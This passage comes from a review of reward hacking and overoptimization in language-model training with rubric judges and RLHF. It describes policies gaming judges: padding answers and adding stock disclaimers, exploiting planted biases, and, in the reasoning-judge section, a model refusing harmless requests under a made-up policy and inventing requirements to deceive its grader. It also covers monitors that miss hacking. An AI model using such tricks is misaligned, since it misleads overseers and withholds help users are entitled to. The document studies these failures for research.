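By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of the newly credited criteria. This share can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine ones become rarer. Genuine gains did run out on the medical prompts, where the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but had fallen to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score continued to rise.

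With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together. With the weak judge, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for larger policies.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of these conversations.

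| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The loss is 25% in the paper's text but 19% in its figures.) With the strong judge, the score levelled off without a clear fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that a policy trained on medical and science rubrics was learning to satisfy its training judge without writing better responses.

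To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 false credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sort the explanations. There were three main kinds of mistake, illustrated here with the sore-throat question:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The answer says that most sore throats are viral but not that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The judge marks the whole criterion as met.
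- **Credit for something unstated (35%).** The answer recommends rest and fluids, and the judge infers that it has advised against antibiotics.
- **Credit for the right topic (29%).** The answer says to see a doctor "if you feel worse", and the judge accepts this as naming symptoms.

All three are modelling errors that reward answers that touch on many topics without being precise. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take the similar proportions as a sign of a general difficulty in checking rubrics, though one model wrote all the explanations of the mistakes and may have described them in similar ways.

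The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 and the strong training judge scored 80, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may be reasonable disagreements. The weak judge was less accurate by the experts' standard too, scoring 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

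### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

The strong judge limited false credits, but the policy trained with it still got worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the starting policy. The panel judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. (The appendix leaves out ties, and its counts work out at about 86% and 82%.)

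The judges working without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but about the same share of their claims were false. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because its answers contained more claims.

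Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

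This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad answer might add. For example, someone writing the sore-throat rubric wouldn't think to include a criterion about honey and babies.

If criteria only reward content, adding a sentence can raise an accurate judge's score by meeting another criterion, but it can't lower the score, even if the sentence is false. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" should discourage false additions, but the judge marks it as met or unmet for the whole answer, so a second false claim doesn't lower the score further. The starting policy met criteria of this kind only 36% of the time, so additional false claims often went unpenalized.

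A policy can easily earn such rewards by adding disclaimers. One criterion requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider, and a single stock sentence meets it on almost any medical question. The policy went from meeting 26% of disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, the largest increase of any category. Anthropic's early assistant had also learned to recommend professional help too often, though it learned this from crowdworkers' choices rather than a rubric.

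The finding that the answers got worse is based entirely on language models' judgments. The experts marked individual criteria, and no person compared whole answers from before and after training. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric also favour the starting policy's style, because the judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. These instructions are sensible for medical questions, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller difference. Doctors or patients might also value the added completeness more than these judges did.

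Still, all three judges separately rated the trained policy lower for factual correctness, which is harder to explain as a matter of taste. The starting policy also scored higher in the other three runs. Training with the stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but didn't eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

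On HealthBench's prompts, the overall rating of the medical policy trained with the strong judge fell by only 0.24 points. A simple explanation is that answers grew less there, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, but the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges in this comparison didn't use them.

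The study didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would have prevented the decline. The researchers call their evidence correlational and ran each combination of field and judge only once. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before training.

### Which biases does a policy find?

Judges also have biases unrelated to any criterion, such as a liking for certain phrases. A real judge has many of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. Their environment, called CHERRL, uses the reward

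biased reward = clean reward + α × b

The clean reward is an ordinary judge's score based on the rubric. A second judge looks for the planted feature, and b is 1 if that judge finds it and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. This is a large bonus, because the researchers counted any response with a clean reward above 0.5 as successful.

They planted four biases, which favoured particular words (such as "empower"), a tone of blessings and friendly closings, self-praise in the answer, and a fixed three-part layout. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

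Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking, in which the biased reward rose while the clean reward stalled or fell. In the other two, tone bias on VerInstruct and layout bias on HealthBench, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bias within the steps that the researchers ran. They suspect that it rarely wrote in those ways on those tasks, so training had little to reinforce.

To compare how easily the policy discovered each bias, they estimated the step at which hacking began. By then the gap between the biased and clean rewards had to be large enough, and the planted feature common enough among high-scoring responses. They also measured whether the feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio:

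odds ratio = odds that a successful response has the feature / odds that an unsuccessful one has it

If 10% of successful responses and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 means that a feature is unrelated to success.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
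| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the policy found a bias sooner when the favoured feature was less associated with bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean reward makes features that accompany good answers more common and those that accompany bad answers rarer, so self-praise takes longer to spread. With only three biases per task, this order would occur on both tasks by chance 1 time in 36.

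The odds ratio also leaves out how often the starting policy shows the feature. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first on mathematics problems with known answers. It multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In CHERRL, the second judge is meant to reward the feature whenever it appears, so the initial frequency may matter more than the odds ratio. That would also fit the two combinations in which no hacking occurred.

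Once the policy had found a bias, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout bias was also the only one that spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, although a larger bonus did make hacking begin sooner.

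Even a trivial bias could cancel the benefit of training. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, and training with the clean reward raised this to 47.4. Training with the bias toward certain words raised it to only 44.4, and training with the bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Both these scores and the clean reward come from model judges, so neither directly measures quality.

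On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the scores of some affected policies barely fell. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training with the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge was biased toward the habits these policies had learned.

They also tested whether a monitor could tell from the training logs when reward hacking began, without seeing the clean reward. A monitor that examined sampled steps separately missed three of the six cases, even when it could see the biased reward. A bias such as a friendly closing looks harmless in a single reply. An agent that could compare early and late responses found all six cases. Its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference in five cases and 82 steps late for the layout bias, which had spread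 gradually.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9, based on how well they followed instructions and whether they were helpful, accurate and harmless.

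The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers used each judge to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps.

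Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored close to their judge's maximum of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in the original experiment, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Rubrics didn't help much more. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used it both when learning to score and when training the policies. The table compares this judge with several others. Agreement with the gold judge is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

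| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary responses, but training with them had opposite results. Plesner and colleagues had also found that the judge with the best agreement isn't always the best one to train with. Training also went better when the judge reasoned longer. A judge that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning per response led to severe reward hacking, while one that wrote about 200 did better and one that wrote about 1,000 did best.

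By the experiment's own measure, a judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning solved the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the trained models' responses, they found that the Llama model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, it claimed that a policy forbade such writing, made up the text of that policy, and added an assessment praising its refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9. They inspected over 100 of this model's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

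The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of another model. The policy won 89.6% of the time in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% of the time on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, whose training judge compared pairs of responses, won 86.2% of the time on the hard prompts. One of its tricks was to add made-up requirements to the user's request that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

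This was a modelling error, because the gold judge's instructions asked for helpfulness and refusing to write a harmless essay isn't helpful. The training judge made the same mistake, so the gap between the two judges' scores didn't reveal it. The training judge may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its skill by learning to imitate its reasoning. That would explain why the judge that learned to reason without this imitation led to an ordinary rise and fall, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

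The researchers had already added warnings against manipulation to the judge's prompt after seeing similar behaviour in early trials. They then added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The policies based on Qwen models were less successful at deception on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have.

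These results make the strong judge's good record in the rubric experiment less reassuring, because GPT-OSS-120B showed no rise in exploitation there over only about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably because they had discovered what worked. But the tasks differed, and marking separate criteria may offer some protection, since a judge can easily see that a refusal doesn't name the symptoms that call for a doctor. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they gave rubrics only to judges that didn't reason, and those judges used them to give a single overall score.

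## Why are subjective criteria more exposed than checkable ones?

Several features of subjective judgment could make a false reward more likely or harder to notice. There is no outside fact to check the judgment against, careful judging takes effort, and the response can influence whoever judges it. A list of criteria also leaves things out, and a single score hides disagreement. Experiments directly support some of these claims, while others are mostly inference. Checkable rewards aren't automatically safe, since policies exploit programs as well as raters and judges.

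### Which problems are fundamental?

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise. They called a problem fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable if better RLHF could deal with it. Some examples are:

| Stage | Fundamental | Tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People can't judge difficult tasks well; responses can mislead them | Raters are careless or biased |
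| Reward model | One reward can't represent a diverse society; optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Testing a reward model is expensive |
| Policy | A policy can fail in use even if its rewards were correct | Training makes responses less varied |

They describe the distinction as soft. Carelessness counts as tractable because better working conditions reduce it, although nothing eliminates it.

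Later work has answered part of this. The 2024 experiment on persuasive wrong answers confirmed that RLHF can teach a policy to mislead people, and theorists have worked out what happens to disagreement among raters when a single reward represents them all. RLVR makes the kind of change a fundamental problem calls for by removing the raters, but it only works where a program can check the answer.

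### No outside fact contradicts the reward

Rewards alone can't show whether a policy is improving, even on tasks with right answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small neural networks with a verifier that accepted some wrong responses. The share of responses the verifier accepted kept rising, while the share that was correct eventually fell.

The same rewards can also be consistent with different facts. If a verifier accepts two kinds of response, the policy receives the same rewards and learns the same behaviour whether both kinds are right or only one is. Finding out how accurate the policy is therefore requires an audit that compares accepted responses with the truth, because the training record doesn't contain that information. In the experiment, the more of the accepted errors the audit covered, the fewer the policy produced at the end of training.

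An auditor can check arithmetic by working out the answer, but can check summaries of the beach post only by asking for another opinion, which may have the same faults as the first. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually test a reward model by asking people to rate the policy it trains, so training and testing tend to fail in the same ways.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among judges can substitute for an outside fact, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models scored each answer on three criteria. The paper calls one of these, task quality, objective because it concerns constraints a reader can verify. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two models, of a model and a person, and of two people.

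| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the last two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between two people. On task quality, it was 88% as high. The answers, judges and raters were the same for all the criteria, so the difference must come from the criteria themselves. But only one criterion was checkable, so the difference could reflect something about that criterion other than its checkability.

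Clearer instructions don't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of a rubric, guided by how often five judges disagreed about each criterion. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

Judges don't always agree on subjective criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models judged research plans. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was about 0.6 on whether a plan handled all the requirements and below 0.35 on whether its rationale was well justified. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge but not the rubric changed the trained policy, so part of what such a policy learns comes from how the judge interprets the rubric.

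Studies show directly that quality can fall while rewards rise, and that judges agree with people less on subjective criteria. This suggests that policies overoptimize more on subjective tasks, but that is an inference, because none of these studies trained the same policy on both subjective and checkable tasks and compared the results.

### Careful judging takes effort

A rater can see at a glance that a response refuses to answer, but finding a factual error may take ten minutes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how this affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error. Agreement on the errors ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. Refusals lowered the overall rating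 most, and factual mistakes lowered it much less.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. Because tone might also affect how many errors a response contains, they checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them in assertive responses. When models wrote less assertively, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer.

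Using more raters or judges helps only with the errors they don't share. If v is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, the average of k judges has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces the error variance to 55% of a single judge's, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. In practice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges brought the scores closer to what the judges had in common, but not to what people thought.

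There is direct evidence that raters use tone as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that training then exaggerates it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but they call this preliminary, and the models also differed in other ways. The DPO experiments described earlier offer better evidence that training exaggerates length.

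Shortcuts also affect checkable questions. The raters could have checked whether a response contained a factual error, but they got it wrong because checking is slow.

### A response can influence its judge

Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on human ratings of two-dimensional images of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. The raters judged honestly, but the policy controlled what they saw.

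Text can do the same through tone, false explanations or an appeal to the judge. The clearest evidence is that Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to give its own answer first.

A program that compares two numbers gives the same result however confidently the response is worded. Programs that run code are less secure because the code may overwrite the tests, as it did in *Countdown-Code*, but developers can lock the test files. A judge has to read the response to score it, so developers can't shield the judge from its wording. Having the judge commit to its own answer first doesn't help much with an essay, because a good essay needn't resemble the judge's.

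Experiments strongly support the claim that subjective criteria are more exposed, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, because researchers need to know the right answer to count how often a response fools its judge. They have to infer that subjective tasks are at least as vulnerable.

### A list of criteria leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers without a rubric and found that rubrics miss faults a reader of the whole answer would notice.

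Checking programs leave things out too, like the checker that accepted a list of labels in place of a general rule. But omissions probably matter more in a rubric than in an answer key. Someone who asks for the total of a column of figures wants little more than the right number. If they ask for advice about a sore throat, they also want it to be short, relevant and free of dangerous asides, and a rubric can't list everything that could go wrong.

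That explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by varying how much of a task's value the criteria cover while keeping the judge and the amount of training the same.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer chatty summaries and 40 prefer plain ones. Everyone judges carefully, and the reward model learns their choices perfectly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, chatty summaries then score log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than plain ones.

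Putting this gap into the formula for the best policy gives

odds of A after training = odds before × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

If the policy starts out using both styles equally and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy writes chatty summaries 98% of the time. The table shows how often it would use style A for other splits and values of β.

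| Raters preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They emphasize that the starting policy matters too. Even with β at 1, the trained policy reproduces the raters' split only if it started out using the two styles equally. If it began with style A 10% of the time, it would end up using it only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer style A.

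The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible policy and that the reward model's scores are on the right scale. Xiao and colleagues note that real reward models often overfit, in which case β may partly correct the scale. Developers often make matters worse by training on the majority's choice alone, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favored one response almost as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every rater's choice.

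Amplifying the majority is useful when the question has a right answer. If 60% of raters can spot the correct sum, a policy that gives it 98% of the time does better than they do. Casper and colleagues likewise say that losing variety can be good or bad, depending on the question, and they class this loss as a tractable problem.

Even for style, matching the raters' split isn't obviously better than always using the majority style. If 60% of users prefer chatty summaries, 40% prefer plain ones, and the policy can't tell them apart, always writing chatty summaries pleases 60% of users. Writing each style in proportion to its support pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The main loss is that the policy has almost stopped writing plain summaries, which it could have offered to people who wanted them.

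Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's preferences. Models trained with their first version sometimes produced gibberish. A modified version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

The arithmetic is exact, but it describes an ideal policy. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models often assigned over 99% probability to the dominant opinion. This finding fits the theory but doesn't show that the reward caused the skew.

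### Whose preferences count?

The odds also don't reflect how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that advises students on college applications. Most of the students who rate it come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

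Suppose 80% of students are wealthy and value other advice 1 point more than advice about the grant, while the other 20% value advice about the grant 10 points more. Averaged across all students, advice about the grant is worth 1.2 points more (2 minus 0.8). But students prefer the other advice in 80% of comparisons. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy would favour the other advice by about a million to one.

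Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income hidden context, meaning something that affects the choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They proved that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the alternatives. Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response but not how strongly. Raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, they might vote against a popular response that they quite like in order to help their favourite.

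Hidden context can arise even among similar people if they judge responses by different goals. Anthropic's early comparison data mixed choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness, and the reward model's input didn't include which goal applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on this data to predict a range of possible scores for each response, and the range showed where the two goals conflicted.

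Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average benefit training can lose when users differ. They define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the trained policy

in the worst case. Each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula in which a number s sets how consistently they pick what they prefer. With s at 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

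(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is 2.5 when s is 5. No method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable benefit, however many users take part. If everyone had the same values, enough comparisons would recover them and the loss would disappear.

For large s, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and constraining KL divergence can make it far worse. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. *Position* (2025) describes another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, which models groups of users separately and optimizes for the worst-off group. Choosing between these methods requires deciding whose benefit counts, which more data can't settle.

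These proofs cover worst cases, and real users may lose much less. But they show that optimizing a single reward can serve people poorly even when the raters and the reward model make no mistakes. Casper and colleagues call the problem of representing a diverse society a limitation of AI alignment itself, not just of RLHF.

### Is disagreement an error?

Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that a reward is unreliable, because people may simply want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined two collections of comparisons with several raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair:

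| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement came from taste or from unclear prompts. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response used 356 words and the other used 53, and neither length is wrong.

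This weakens the argument that disagreement shows raters to be unreliable, but strengthens the argument against combining their choices into one score. It also complicates the idea of overoptimization, which is defined by a fall in the true reward. When users want different things, there may be no single true reward. For example, a policy that becomes steadily chattier can get better for one reader and worse for another.

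### Checkable rewards fail too

The faulty tests and checkers described earlier show that policies can also exploit checkable rewards badly, and learned judgment is sometimes the remedy. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) returned to the *Countdown-Code* task and combined the test program's reward with a score from a network that learned to tell demonstrations from the policy's own responses. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, and accuracy nearly matched that of a policy trained on the true reward. This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

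Training on the demonstrations or the network's score alone led to little cheating but also little improvement. Raising accuracy required the program, and the learned score kept the policy from cheating. Casper and colleagues similarly list protection against reward hacking as an advantage of human feedback over handwritten rewards.

Some subjective tasks also train well on few labels. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to make GPT-2's stories happier. Raters could recognize a happy passage by reading it, and their reaction was close to what the researchers wanted. Training for many more steps, or in conversations with the same user, might still have made the cheerfulness tiresome.

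### Difficulty and taste

"Subjective" often covers two different properties: a criterion may be hard to judge, or it may have no right answer. The study of Indian languages put hallucinations among its subjective criteria, although whether a statement is made up is usually a matter of fact. The following examples separate the two properties:

| | A fact can settle it | No fact can settle it |
|---|---|---|
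| Quick to judge | Is the summary under 40 words? | Does the story sound happy? |
| Slow to judge | Is every medical claim true? | Is the research plan worth pursuing? |

Shortcuts and persuasion depend mainly on how hard a response is to judge, so they affect medical claims as well as research plans and should matter less for happy stories. The loss of minority preferences depends on differences in taste, so it affects happy stories even if every rater is careful. Both problems are harder to detect when there is no outside fact to check the response against.

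Much of the evidence that subjective criteria are more exposed compares quick checks of fact with slow judgments, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from taste. Ziegler's stories suggest that taste alone doesn't necessarily make a reward easy to exploit. A more direct test would train one policy on quick judgments of fact and another on quick judgments of taste, using the same number of labels for each, and have new raters score both throughout training.

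## What reduces overoptimization, and at what cost?

Most remedies address either modelling error (the parsley in the restaurant example) or specification error (the butter). Developers can also leave the reward as it is and stop training before its faults do much damage, but this only works if they can tell when to stop.

### New comparisons as the policy changes

Optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the most direct remedy is to keep having raters compare the policy's current responses. Bai and colleagues did this with Anthropic's early assistant, updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new comparisons.

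Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds in a small simulation. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied three choices:

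| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons to learn from | The latest round's, all rounds', or a sample from each round |
| Reward | The latest reward model, the average or minimum of all rounds' scores, or one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend of the last round's starting and final policies |

Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round. Learning from the comparisons collected in all rounds helped far more than the alternatives. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but discarded earlier progress, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

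Each round requires new ratings, and training a reward model on all the ratings takes longer every round. New ratings also repeat any preference the raters share. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons during training, but their policy still learned to copy because raters kept choosing the copies. Wolf and colleagues' gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so their experiment couldn't show this kind of failure.

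### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score, so exploiting an error in just one model earns less reward. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested ensembles in 2023. According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, this work showed that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, especially if the models already differed before they were trained on comparisons. But a policy could still exploit errors that all the models shared.

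Since averaging doesn't remove shared errors, Afrin and Shihab calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges whose errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Suppose best-of-n picks the response with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the winner's score will on average exceed its true quality by at most

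σ × √(2 log n / effective number)

The table applies these formulas to best-of-1,000 with σ = 1. Disagreement is the average variance of the judges' scores for the same response.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit on overrating | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.7 | – |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

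Ten judges with highly correlated errors are barely better than one. They also disagree less than judges with independent errors, so agreement within an ensemble is a poor sign that its scores are right. Some methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the judges disagree. This discourages responses that exploit one judge's error, but not responses that exploit an error all the judges share.

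Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, because no analysis of the scores alone can reveal one. In Zhou's experiment with judges from three model families, over half of the wrong answers passed all three, which suggests that shared errors are common in practice.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute, because every model has to score every response. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model avoids this extra compute during training.

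### Capping the score

Constrained optimization aims for a score that is high enough rather than the highest possible one. The simplest version caps the reward, so the policy gains nothing by scoring above the cap. Another version adds a penalty whose weight increases while the average score is above the cap and decreases while it is below the cap.

A cap is most useful when the reward has several parts and one becomes unreliable before the others. The harmlessness score of Anthropic's early assistant soon reached the top of the range covered by the comparisons, and the reward model had little data there. A cap just below that level would have removed the incentive to refuse more and more, while still letting the policy become more helpful.

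But developers have to find the level at which a score stops tracking quality, which requires measuring quality independently at several points in training. That level may change when they alter another part of the reward. A cap also doesn't correct scoring mistakes below it. For example, if a flat refusal already scores as high as the cap allows, a thoughtful explanation can't score higher.

### Calibrated judges

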